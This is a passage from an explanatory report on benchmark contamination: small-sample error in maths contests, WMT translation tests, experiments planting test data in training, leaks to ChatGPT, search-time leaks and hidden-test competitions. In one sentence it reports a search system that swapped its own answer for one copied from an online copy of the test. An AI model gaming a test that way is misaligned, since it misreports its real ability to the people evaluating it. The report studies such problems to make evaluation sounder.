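SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy on 30 problems, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.073, or about 7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 66% to 94%. With 280 questions, the size of BioASQ's 2026 test, the standard error would be about 2.4 points if each answer were simply right or wrong. Collecting that many AIME problems would take more than nine years, and by then most would no longer be fresh. BioASQ loses some of the advantage of its larger size because it scores each type of question separately. For its 65 yes/no questions, the standard error at 80% accuracy would be 5 points.

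Researchers often run a model many times on each problem. This reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but does nothing about luck in which problems the organisers happened to choose. With k attempts per problem, the variance of the score is

Var = (V + W/k)/n

V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between problems, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same problem. Making more attempts at each problem shrinks only the second term.

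Suppose a model always solves 20 of the 30 problems, solves eight of them half the time and never solves the other two. Its expected score is 80%. The variance between problems, V, is 0.093, and the average variance between attempts at the same problem, W, is 0.067. The standard error is 7.3 points with one attempt per problem and 6.1 with four, and it approaches 5.6 as the number of attempts grows. Reducing it below 5.6 would require more problems.

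MathArena's published margins of error are smaller than this because they treat every attempt as a separate observation. Four attempts at each of 30 problems count as 120 answers, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points at 80% accuracy. *Beyond Benchmarks* tests these margins with simulated repeat runs, and the 95% intervals contain the true value 96% of the time. But the simulations keep the problems fixed, so they show that the margins are right for new attempts at the same problems, not for next year's contest. Jang and colleagues generate 50 answers per problem, which measures performance on those problems very precisely but makes a score only slightly more informative about new ones.

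Thirty problems are also a small sample for comparing two models, even when both attempt the same ones. Suppose one model solves 25 and another solves 22, a difference of 10 percentage points. If the first solved four problems that the second missed and missed one that the second solved, the comparison depends on five problems. Two equally good models would split five such problems 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, 37.5% of the time.

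Combining contests makes rankings more precise. In the 2025 results, Balunovic and colleagues could place GPT-5 only between first and ninth on the AIME alone, but between first and fourth on all four short-answer contests. They also found correlations above 0.8 between the rankings from the AIME, HMMT and the Carnegie Mellon contest. These correlations suggest that the contests agree on broad differences between models, but they are less informative about the best models. The models in the study scored from 3% to 95% on the AIME, and almost any reasonable test would rank models that far apart in a similar order.

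### New problems, near-perfect scores

Models saturated short-answer contests in 2026, as Balunovic and colleagues had predicted might happen as early as that year. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, no longer tests new ones on the AIME. On its combined test of AIME 2024 and 2025, the best model had reached 98.1% by April 2026, and fewer than two problems out of 60 separated the top 12 models.

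GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, two months after the contests, so its scores alone do not rule out contamination. But Claude Opus 4.6, which got a nearly perfect score on AIME 2026, came out in the same month as the contest, so Anthropic could hardly have trained it on the problems.

Proof contests became easy for models almost as quickly. The best model available before USAMO 2025 scored just under 5% on it. On USAMO 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 98%. Epoch AI gave a difficulty rating of 9 to two problems from the 2025 USAMO and IMO, and when it reviewed the results, no model had solved either problem even once.

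The December 2025 Putnam is an especially clean test because the organisers gave MathArena the problems at the time of the contest and the official graders marked the models' proofs. A DeepSeek model scored 86% in a system that repeatedly checked and improved its proofs. That score would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

Scores saturated despite the new problems because organisers choose problems to suit students, whose ability changes little from year to year. A new AIME removes any advantage a model gained by memorising the previous one, but it is not meant to be harder. BioASQ's yes/no questions have the same weakness.

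MathArena has responded by looking for harder problems. By May 2026 it had retired every contest in its original set except Project Euler, a website that regularly posts new mathematical programming problems. For a test called Apex, the team searched 2025 contests for problems that four leading models had failed to solve in four attempts each. Late in the process 24 problems remained, but the team discarded half of them as flawed after closer checks. Flawed problems are a common risk when a test consists of questions that models get wrong.

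GPT-5.5 has since scored 80% on the remaining 12 problems, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points because there are so few. The problems come from contests held between January and August 2025, so GPT-5.5 may have seen them in training. Choosing the hardest problems from past contests made the test more difficult, but it also made contamination more likely and the scores less precise.

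MathArena also adds about 30 questions a month that it writes based on recent mathematics papers. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on these questions. In a related test, models were asked to prove statements that the team had altered to make them false. A model passed if it did not claim to have a proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 38%, although both had scored at least 95% on USAMO 2026.

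## The WMT translation tests

Yearly translation tests usually use published texts, whereas mathematics contests use new problems, even if some resemble older ones. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) picks recent texts and commissions reference translations, which serve as the gold answers. A model's training data may therefore include the texts it has to translate, but it should not include the reference translations.

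WMT started as a workshop in 2006. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) lists 32 language pairs in the main 2025 competition, while the final report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025), lists 30. Thirty-six teams entered, and the organisers added 24 other systems, including commercial language models and online translation services.

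### New translations of published texts

The organisers looked for the most recent texts they could find, to limit overlap with the models' training data. The English texts came mainly from four domains:

| Domain | Texts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| News | opinion articles from news sites | published February 2025 |
| Social | conversations on the social network Mastodon | collected March and April 2025 |
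| Literary | two chapters of an amateur story | published April 2025 |
| Speech | automatic transcripts of short YouTube clips | not given |

Each domain supplied about 9,000 words. The Japanese literary texts are two much older short stories, from 1938 and 1942, which the organisers chose partly because an online archive had recently added them.

For news, social media and speech, the organisers collected more texts than they needed and kept the hardest. A program estimated how well systems would translate each text, using only the source, and the organisers checked the selection by hand and threw out garbled texts. Unlike the AIME, which has to suit students, WMT can make its test harder as systems improve.

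Professional agencies wrote the reference translations. All the source texts were originally written in the language that systems had to translate from. The organisers insist on this because translated text has an unnatural style that can distort the results. It also helps against contamination, because if a source text were itself a translation, the original might be online and would be a ready-made answer.

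Under WMT's 2025 schedule, entrants had one week, from June 26 to July 3, to download the source texts and upload their translations. In 2026 they had two weeks.

### Human graders

People could not grade every system in 2025, so the organizers used automatic metrics to select about 18 per language pair. For most pairs, graders then marked the errors in each translation and gave it a score, a method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). They also graded the human references as if another system had produced them.

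Human grading changed the results a lot. A small model called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except one, but graders rated it well below the best systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, finishing in the top group for 14 pairs. Some entrants had tuned their systems on the metrics the organisers used for the automatic ranking, which can raise scores without improving translations.

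The human references reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. A system that had memorised and repeated the references would have missed the top group in the other nine. But it would have gained a lot in Icelandic, where the reference scored 20 points higher than the best system.

After each test, WMT publishes the source texts, references, submissions and human scores, and entrants use them to develop their next systems. For example, in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) used the 2025 test to compare ways of choosing the best of several translations. Old tests also end up in training data. In 2023, researchers searching the Pile, a dataset used to train language models, found a document from WMT's 2020 English–Inuktitut test.

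### Planting a translation test in training data

*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) planted WMT's 2023 test in training data to measure how much it helps a model to have seen the source text, the reference or both. The study trained two models, with one billion and eight billion parameters, on 325 billion tokens. About 60% of the data was English text, 35% was text in other languages and 5% was sentences paired with their translations.

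The researchers first searched this corpus for the test examples. They counted a match if one continuous matching run covered more than 70% of the tokens in either the source or the reference. They therefore dropped 681 of the 10,172 examples from the 2023 test. In most matches, only the source or the reference was in the corpus. When both were, the sentences were usually simple, such as "I give this book 10 stars!"

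They then trained a clean model, saved copies of it at several points and continued training each copy with test examples mixed in. They varied three things:

- **Content:** the source text alone, the reference alone, or both together in the format of the test. For one German example, the first version was just "Diego Cocca wird neuer Nationaltrainer von Mexiko", the second was just the English translation, and the third had both, each labelled with its language.
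- **Timing:** 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or spread randomly between 30% and 90%.
- **Frequency:** one, ten or 100 copies of each example.

The main measure was BLEU, which compares a machine translation with the reference:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word runs in the machine translation that also appear in the reference, and B lowers the score if the translation is too short. A word-for-word copy of the reference scores 100, while a good translation in different words can score much lower. BLEU is therefore very sensitive to memorised references.

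The table shows the average change in BLEU compared with the clean model, calculated from the paper's scores for its ten main language pairs. The researchers planted these examples 90% of the way through training.

| Copies | 1B: source only | 1B: reference only | 1B: both | 8B: source only | 8B: reference only | 8B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +2.3 |
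| 10 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +3.7 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +8.7 |
| 100 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +5.8 | −0.5 | +1.4 | +16.0 |

Training on only the source text made almost no difference, even with 100 copies. Training on many copies of only the reference helped the larger model slightly. Training on both helped a lot, and the larger model gained more than twice as much as the smaller one. Across all the timings, the largest gains for a single language pair were about 30 points for the larger model and 9 for the smaller.

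Timing mattered because the effect of the planted examples partly faded as training continued. When the researchers planted 100 copies of the source texts and their translations early in training, the larger model's German–English score jumped to about 70, then fell to about 40 by the end, compared with 34 for the clean model. Planting the same examples late gave a final score of 48. Spreading them through training generally had the largest lasting effect, which is probably the most realistic case, since developers usually shuffle their training data.

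### Memory or better translation?

Training on test examples can also make a model better at translation, so some of the improvement could be real. To find out, Kocyigit and colleagues also ran the models on WMT's 2024 test, which they had not planted in the training data. The next table gives the larger model's average gain on the four of the ten main language pairs for which the paper also lists 2024 scores. The researchers had planted both the source texts and their translations late in training.

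| Copies | Gain on 2023 test (planted) | Gain on 2024 test (not planted) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 2.7 | 13.3 |

About two thirds of the gain from one copy also appeared on the new test, but most of the gain from 100 copies disappeared. A new test therefore removes most of the advantage from heavy contamination, though a smaller improvement carries over. That improvement may come from better translation or from familiarity with the test's format, which Spiesberger and colleagues suspected for MuSR.

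Test files often store source texts and references separately, so the researchers also added them to the training data as unconnected texts. One copy of each late in training still raised scores more than the reference alone, but less than a matched pair did. The effect was larger when the source and reference appeared at the same training step. A model can apparently connect a text with its translation even if the data doesn't link them.

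Contamination had no measurable effect on translation scores for Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba, three languages the researchers had deliberately left out of the rest of the training data. Scores for translation into English stayed below 2 BLEU even with 100 copies of the leaked translations. A model apparently needs other training data in a language before it can benefit from such leaks.

The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences in these tables could be chance. A one-point difference in BLEU means different things at different score levels, so the comparison between the 2023 and 2024 tests is approximate. The main pattern still holds for MetricX, which estimates how bad the errors are instead of counting shared words. For Czech–Ukrainian, adding 100 copies of both the source and its translation late in training halved the larger model's error score from 6.1 to 3.0,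 while adding the source alone raised it slightly, to 6.8. The effect grew between one and eight billion parameters, but it is unclear from this study whether it keeps growing in much larger commercial models.

### When is an old text a problem?

The freshness argument depends on organisers writing new questions. WMT does not strictly do this, because its source texts are already public. A model that finished training in April 2025 could have trained on the February news articles in that year's test, although the organisers did not release the test until June. Kocyigit and colleagues' results suggest that training on the source text alone does little harm in translation. The main concern is whether the model could have trained on the source together with a translation of it.

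The argument also assumes that no near-copies of the questions are online. For a translation test, the most harmful near-copy is an earlier translation of the same text. Choosing recent texts helps because people have had less time to translate them, although some news sites publish the same article in several languages. The two old Japanese stories are riskier because someone may already have put a Chinese translation of either one online. A model could then have trained on both the story and its translation, even though WMT's own reference was new.

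BioASQ questions are also based on published text, but the translation results don't carry over directly, because a PubMed abstract may state the answer to a question that an expert later writes about it, while a German article doesn't contain its English translation. Training on the abstract could therefore help a model on BioASQ, even though training on the source text didn't help with translation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no measurable benefit from snippets in a training corpus, but their evidence was indirect. An experiment like this one, with abstracts planted in the training data, would be a better test. BioASQ does have the protection that mattered most in translation, because its experts write new questions and gold answers for each test.

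### Tests without human references

In 2026 WMT largely stopped commissioning translations from scratch. According to WMT's 2026 page on automatic evaluation, any references would be machine translations that people had corrected, or translations selected and reviewed automatically. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten of the 23 language pairs had no human reference.

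Human graders can compare a translation directly with the source text, so the test doesn't need a reference translation that could leak beforehand. This protection ends once the organisers publish the submissions and scores, because a highly rated machine translation is almost as useful for training as a human reference.

If a translator corrects the output of a commercial machine translation service, the service's provider receives the source text before the competition. This is probably harmless if the provider never sees the corrected translation. But the corrected translation will tend to resemble the service's output, so metrics that compare wording may favour that service's system.

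Kanojia and colleagues built substitute reference translations for 16 language pairs, including the ten that had no human references. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, most of them several times with different prompts. Three automatic metrics scored the translations, and a program chose one for each document. GPT-5.5 then corrected a few of the weakest choices.

At first, the program chose 154 translations that appeared to be in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms, but most of the rest were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. The metrics had given these translations high scores because they reward fluent text regardless of its language. A penalty for the wrong language solved the problem.

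WMT's graders later scored the substitute references as if they were a competing system. The references scored about as well as the strongest entrants where the program had chosen a leading model's translation, but up to 17 points lower where it had not. Anyone who scores a new model against these references will therefore be relying on translations of very uneven quality.

The 2026 findings paper is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", according to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, which refers to a new grading method. For 2026, WMT planned to have people compare translations from all the systems but see fewer and fewer from the weaker ones. This would reduce the organisers' reliance on automatic metrics, which had been misleading in 2025.

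### Commercial models and the constrained track

WMT cannot inspect the training data of commercial models such as GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2025 the organisers ran these models themselves during the submission period and gave them all the same basic instructions. New references and quick testing protect against contamination even when the training data are secret. The providers received the source texts, but running the models did not require the references.

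The organisers also divide systems into two tracks, constrained and unconstrained. The unconstrained track is open to any system. A constrained system can have at most 20 billion parameters, and its makers must release them under a licence that allows at least non-commercial use. Constrained systems compete only with each other, while unconstrained systems compete with everyone. If a system's training information is not public, the preliminary report for 2025 places it in the unconstrained track.

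Readers can infer little about a model's training data from its entry in the constrained track. The 2025 rules mention publicly available training data, but according to the final report, the organisers did not restrict training data in either track. WMT's 2026 task page allows any data that lets entrants release their weights. Many entrants start from models such as Qwen or Gemma. Anyone can download these models, but their full training data are not public, so outsiders cannot search the data for old WMT tests.

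Open weights do help in other ways. Other researchers can run the same model later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted one. They can also look for signs of memorisation in the model's token probabilities, although this is often unreliable. If a base model was available for download before the organisers commissioned the references, its training data cannot have included them, though an entrant could have trained the model on them afterwards.

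An earlier version of the constrained track came closer to solving the contamination problem because it limited entrants to publicly listed training data, which anyone could search. But the same rule today would exclude most of the models that people want to compare. Even the current size limit excludes the largest models, so the track cannot be used to check whether a commercial model's score is free of contamination. For 2026, WMT planned to include fewer commercial models and more open-weight models, except in a few language pairs.

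## ClinIQLink and the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, where entrants never see the questions

Entrants in BioASQ and WMT download the questions and run their own systems, many of which send every question to a commercial model. If the provider trains a later model on those questions, the test is no longer fresh for that model.

For BioASQ, the leak mostly makes the questions public earlier, since the organisers later publish them with gold answers for the next year's entrants. A leak is more serious for a test whose makers want to reuse it.

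### Test questions sent to ChatGPT

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024) estimated how much test material researchers sent to ChatGPT in its first year. The review found 255 papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2022 to October 2023, of which 212 were relevant. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on text entered on the ChatGPT website, but not on text sent through its API, the interface for other programs. The estimate therefore covers only the 90 of the 212 papers (42%) that used the website. Together, they exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets.

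These totals are rough. If a paper did not mention taking a sample, Balloccu and colleagues assumed its authors had sent the whole dataset. When several papers used the same dataset, they counted only the largest leak. About 260,000 items, or 5.6% of the total, came from separate test or development sets. Most of the others came from datasets that the papers did not divide into training and test parts. Users could opt out of having their data used for training, but none of the papers mentioned doing so.

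The study shows only what OpenAI could have trained on. It is also unclear how much a model gains from training on a question without its answer. Balloccu and colleagues think a prompt is more useful than the same question on a web page because it also explains the task, and they cite an experiment in which training on such text helped even without answers. But when Kocyigit and colleagues planted translation tests in training data, the source text alone made almost no difference. In the worst leaks among the 90 papers, researchers included the answers, either as worked examples or so that ChatGPT could grade other systems.

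OpenAI's 2023 policy doesn't reliably show what providers do now, though Anthropic may still train on data that users have allowed it to use. Entrants can reduce the risk by choosing a service and settings that rule out training on their data, but the organisers can't see whether they have.

### Answers found by web search

A model can also find a published test while it is answering the questions. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three of Perplexity's search-based systems on the public tests GPQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2,500 difficult questions written by experts). They logged every page the systems retrieved and looked for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models. The systems found a copy for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to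 4% of GPQA questions. In one case, a system worked out its own answer, compared it with the one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's answer instead.

Questions with copies online might be easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if this means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole of HLE would be only about half a point. Copies and discussions of the questions on other sites may also have helped. When the researchers used Perplexity's date filter to exclude pages newer than the test, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, although the filter can miss pages that have no date.

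*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at six medical tests and searched the whole web for leaks, not just one site. The study mainly used Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba system that shows every search it makes. A language model checked whether the pages Tongyi read gave away the answer. The table is based on the study's counts.

| Test | Questions | Answer found online (%) | Accuracy without search (%) | Accuracy with search (%) | Accuracy where answer found (%) |
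|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 94.9 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.6 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 88.9 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 97.1 |
| HLE (medical) | 149 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 100 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 | 73.9 |

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams and are widely available on exam-preparation sites. If the system would have answered 72% of the leaked MedMCQA questions correctly without search, the same rate as on the test as a whole, the leaks added about five points to its score, a third of its gain from searching.

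Wang and colleagues put the inflation on HLE at up to 4%. They seem to have compared the score on all 149 questions with the score on the 77 for which no search result pointed to a dataset or exam site. But the system found the answers to only three HLE questions, which could have added at most two points to its score. The checking model does miss some leaks, however, and on Medbullets it caught 83% of those that people had identified.

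Commercial systems can retrieve the same pages. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% even without search, and 99% with it. Another system, Valyu, found no MedQA answers, apparently because it searches selected sources such as PubMed. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test made from PubMed articles.

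Someone who reruns an old BioASQ test has to let the model search PubMed but block its access to the published gold answers. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every system the same closed collection of documents to search, which for BioASQ could be a copy of PubMed.

### ClinIQLink: one team out of 43

Organisers can prevent both kinds of leak by running the systems themselves. Entrants then have no questions to send to a commercial model, and the organisers can cut off web access during the test.

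ClinIQLink, a medical question-answering competition organised by researchers at the US National Library of Medicine, kept its questions hidden from entrants in 2025. *Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes how teams submitted their systems as containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The organisers ran the containers on a competition website or on a University of Maryland computing cluster. Systems could search a document collection if the team included one in the container.

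A program that included Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model generated about 20,000 questions and answers from openly available medical texts, whereas BioASQ has experts write its questions. The organisers paid medical students to check some of them against the source passages. The organisers set aside 1,062 that the students had disputed or commented on, and kept 4,978 that the students had rated as highly relevant to a general practitioner. A second student had checked about half of the questions they kept. A model may well have been trained on the source texts, but not on the test questions, which the organisers have kept private so that they can use them again.

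The questions come in seven formats, including true/false, multiple choice and finding the faulty step in an argument. Forty-three teams registered, but only one, Preceptor AI, submitted a system that ran. Colelough and colleagues do not explain why the others dropped out. Packaging a system to run on somebody else's computer takes more work than uploading a file of answers, and may be impossible if the system depends on a commercial model.

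Most of the leaderboard therefore consists of 22 downloadable models that the organisers ran as baselines. Llama 3.3 70B came first with an overall score of 0.541, followed by Mistral Large with 0.530. The best of Preceptor AI's three entries came sixth, with 0.512. Llama's result is suspect because the model had helped write the questions. It scored almost the same as Mistral Large on multiple-choice and true/false questions, so its small lead came from the other formats and may reflect familiarity with its own phrasing.

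The scoring was unreliable even though the questions were private. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus got none of the 813 true/false questions right, though guessing would have gotten about half, presumably because the scoring program could not read its answers. For questions with written answers, Colelough and colleagues found that their automatic measures did not separate the best models from mediocre ones, so they asked people to rank the answers instead.

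### The AI Mathematical Olympiad prize

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, has a similar design and has attracted far more entrants. Its third competition, run on the data-science site Kaggle, had more than 4,000 teams, according to *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). Each team submits a program, which Kaggle runs on problems the team never sees.

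Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, describes the third competition from an entrant's point of view. Each program had five hours on a single H100, a powerful graphics processor, to solve 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Programs could not call outside models, so entrants had to use models they could download. Nitarach used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with 117 billion parameters. Nitarach's program attempted each problem eight times and took a weighted vote among the answers.

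AIMO uses two sets of hidden problems. During the competition, teams see their scores on one set, called the public leaderboard even though its problems are not public. The other set, the private leaderboard, decides the result. In the first competition, in 2024, each set had 50 problems, and a team had to solve at least 47 in each to win the largest share of the money, according to the AIMO Prize website.

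The private set is necessary because teams can submit many times and keep whatever scores best. Nitarach ran the same program 21 times and got between 34 and 42 problems right, with an average of 39.3. The problems were the same each time, so the differences came from randomness in the model's answers and variations in the hardware. If p is the chance that one run reaches a certain score, the chance that at least one of k runs reaches it is

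P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Nitarach estimates that a single run has a 5.6% chance of scoring 42 or more. Over Nitarach's 42 submissions, the chance of at least one such score would be 91%. A team could therefore score almost three problems above its average without improving anything. One prompt change appeared to help when it scored 41, but two repeat runs scored 38 and 34.

A second set of problems removes most of this advantage. In the 2025 competition, NVIDIA's winning team stopped improving on the public leaderboard in the final days. It then came first on the private leaderboard with 34 out of 50, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*.

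The 2024 winner had solved 29 problems. In the third competition, the top leaderboard score was 46 when Nitarach wrote in April 2026. The increase may reflect rapid progress, but the scores are not directly comparable. The 46 is a leaderboard score rather than a winning score, and each competition had new problems. The computers also changed, from four smaller L4 processors in 2025 to one H100 in 2026.

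Most of the differences between Nitarach's entries came from the choice of model. With the same number of attempts, a smaller version of gpt-oss averaged 31, eight fewer than the larger one, while the changes to the prompt did not reliably improve the score. The choice of model also mattered in the organisers' tests, which compared gpt-oss-120b with a smaller NVIDIA model whose developers report gold-medal performance on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The NVIDIA model did worse on both sets of hidden problems, however many attempts it had. Its training data might have contained the Olympiad problems, but it may also be better at writing proofs than at finding the numerical answers that AIMO asks for.

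Given 100 attempts per problem, the downloadable model gpt-oss-120b found the right answer at least once for about 49 of the 50 private problems. The remaining difficulty is choosing the right answer from many attempts, so models may soon saturate a similar set.

Because the problems are still unpublished, the organisers can reuse some of them. Štefánik and colleagues plan to use 30 problems from the third competition to test whether a program can predict when a model that solved a problem will fail on a slightly altered version. Entrants again submit containers, which the organisers run without an internet connection.

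In June 2026, the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a competition with six new problems, in which experts grade written proofs. It allows only models from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, whose developers publish both the models and their training data. Once outsiders know the problems, they can search that data for similar ones. They could not do this for gpt-oss-120b, whose training data is secret.

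### The price of keeping a test private

A hidden test that runs only on the organisers' computers excludes the best commercial models, because their developers do not hand them over. Its results can therefore understate what AI can do. The best entrant in the 2025 AIMO competition solved 34 of the 50 problems, but commercial models given enough computing power solved all 50 in a separate evaluation with OpenAI, according to Nitarach.

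Organisers can include commercial models if the questions need to stay secret for only a few days. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, tested five systems on ten research problems between October 2 and 5, 2026. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions. ProofCouncil, a system built by academics on top of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. A system based on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, solved none. The providers could have stored the problems, but had no time to train on them before the test. On October 14, First Proof published everything, including the problems, the solutions and the experts' reports, so it will need new problems for the next batch in January 2027.

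Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) want to keep the same questions secret for much longer in *M-GATE*, which tests how well models know 30 languages, from English to Fijian. In one part, models decide whether sentences are grammatical, and in the other they translate English sentences into another language and back. The makers run the models themselves, 53 so far, and add new ones to a public leaderboard. The only examples they publish are a few that are not in the test. Because the questions stay the same, the makers can track progress from one model to the next.

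But secrecy is hard to maintain when testing many models. The linguists chose the sentences on which current leading models did worst, so the companies hosting those models probably received the sentences before the first official test. Language models from three providers also judge the translations, which requires giving them the original English sentences. As with ChatGPT in 2023, M-GATE's protection from contamination depends partly on whether these companies train on what customers send them.

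Choosing difficult questions also tends to select faulty ones, as MathArena found with its Apex test. On M-GATE's grammar questions, the best model's answers had a correlation of just 0.36 with the answer key, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That could mean that models know much less grammar than their fluent writing suggests, as Burkert and colleagues believe, or that parts of the key are debatable. The linguists checked each other's work, but outsiders cannot check the sentences themselves.

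*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* raises further objections to private tests. The organisers can become a bottleneck, and the cost may put off people who develop open models. The paper mentions TRUCE, a system that can run a model and a private test together in a secure computing environment and that includes checks on the test's quality. This could reduce the need for trust, but a company would still have to agree to put its model in that environment.

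### Publishing a test that models cannot learn from

The same paper proposes publishing test questions in a form that models can answer but developers cannot use for training. The method relies on the KV cache, a feature of the Transformer, which is the design behind most current language models. A Transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, it calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. It stores them in the KV cache so that it does not have to process the text again for each new word.

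To continue a text, the model needs only this cache and its internal state for the last token, taken from the second-to-last layer. Ordinary training also needs the tokens themselves, because the model learns by predicting them. The test makers would therefore run each question through a model and publish

(keys and values from every layer, last internal state, gold answer)

They would leave out the question's wording, but the gold answer could stay in plain text, since a model would have no question to connect it with. Kocyigit and colleagues' translation experiment offers some support for this, because training on references without their source texts raised scores only slightly.

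For this to work, nobody should be able to recover the question from the cache with reasonable effort, and a model should answer about as well from the cache as from the original text. The cache must also work for other models, but each model has its own internal numbers, so the paper suggests preparing the test with one widely used "anchor" model and translating the cache for the others. It cites earlier experiments in which researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance.

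Nobody has yet shown that the whole scheme works. The paper argues from related research and does not build or test such a benchmark. It acknowledges that attackers have already reconstructed text from KV caches, although this was much harder with the attention mechanism that many newer models use. A simpler attack is to ask the model to repeat the question, which would probably work if the model can answer the question from its cache. Any defence would have to block this without stopping the model from answering. The test makers could withhold the anchor model, but then outsiders would again depend on them to prepare or check the test.

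The files would be large too. A cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 50 gigabytes with Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model. Keeping 12% of it, which the paper reports is enough to maintain performance, would still take 6 gigabytes. The method is also unsuitable for conversations and for tasks in which a model acts and sees the results, because the text changes during the test.

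## LiveCodeBench and other tests refreshed more often than yearly

Organisers do not have to keep a test secret if they can add new questions often enough. Programming websites hold contests every week or two, which gives researchers a steady supply of new problems. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects these problems and records each contest's date, so an evaluator can score a model using only problems that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

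LiveCodeBench's problems stay online without a short deadline like BioASQ's, so anyone can run a new model on them months later. A result is therefore only as reliable as the model's stated cutoff.

### From a weekly contest to a score

By May 2024, LiveCodeBench had 511 problems from 13 months of contests on three websites: 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and nine from Codeforces. A program copies each problem's description and contest date, along with any solutions and tests the site makes available. Jain and colleagues left out problems with several correct answers, which are hard to mark automatically. They also left out the most difficult problems, because models in 2024 could solve almost none of them.

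Contest sites judge a program by running it on hidden tests. AtCoder publishes its tests afterwards, but LeetCode does not, so LiveCodeBench used GPT-4 Turbo to write code that generates suitable inputs. Problems average about 17 tests, and a faulty program can still pass if none of them triggers the fault.

In the main task, a model writes ten programs for each problem. Its score on a problem is the fraction of those programs that pass every test, and its overall score is the average over all problems from the chosen period. In other tasks, the model repairs a faulty program or predicts what a program will output.

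If a model's cutoff is the end of October 2023, the evaluator uses problems from November onwards. If the developer has not published a cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date. To compare several models on the same fresh problems, the evaluator has to start from the latest cutoff. For example, Jain and colleagues included DeepSeek models from September 2023, which left only 349 of the 511 problems.

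A recent cutoff also makes a score less precise, because fewer problems were published after it. LiveCodeBench gained about 39 problems a month. For a model that solves half the problems, the standard error is about 8 points one month after its cutoff and 3.3 points after six. Frequent updates supply new problems sooner, but an evaluator still has to wait until there are enough for a precise score.

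### Drops after the cutoff

In 2024, Jain and colleagues found that three models did much worse on newer LeetCode problems. The drop was clearest for DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter programming model. Its base version, which had only been through pre-training, solved about 60% of the problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month the model was released. The older problems had therefore probably leaked into the pre-training corpus. GPT-4o's score dropped on problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches the cutoff Jain and colleagues give for it.

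Harder problems could also cause a drop, as with the AIME, but then GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models should have done worse too, and they showed no drastic change over the same months. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable for all the models, including DeepSeek's. The paper does not explain the difference between the sites. Perhaps more people post solutions to LeetCode problems, which many programmers use to prepare for job interviews.

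There were only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so the score for a single month can easily be off by 10 points or more. DeepSeek's drop was far too large to be sampling error. The third model, Mistral's Codestral, solved 36.5% of problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. This 8-point drop could be chance. If the problems were spread evenly over the 13 months, its standard error would be about 4 points for all three sites together and 6 or 7 for LeetCode alone.

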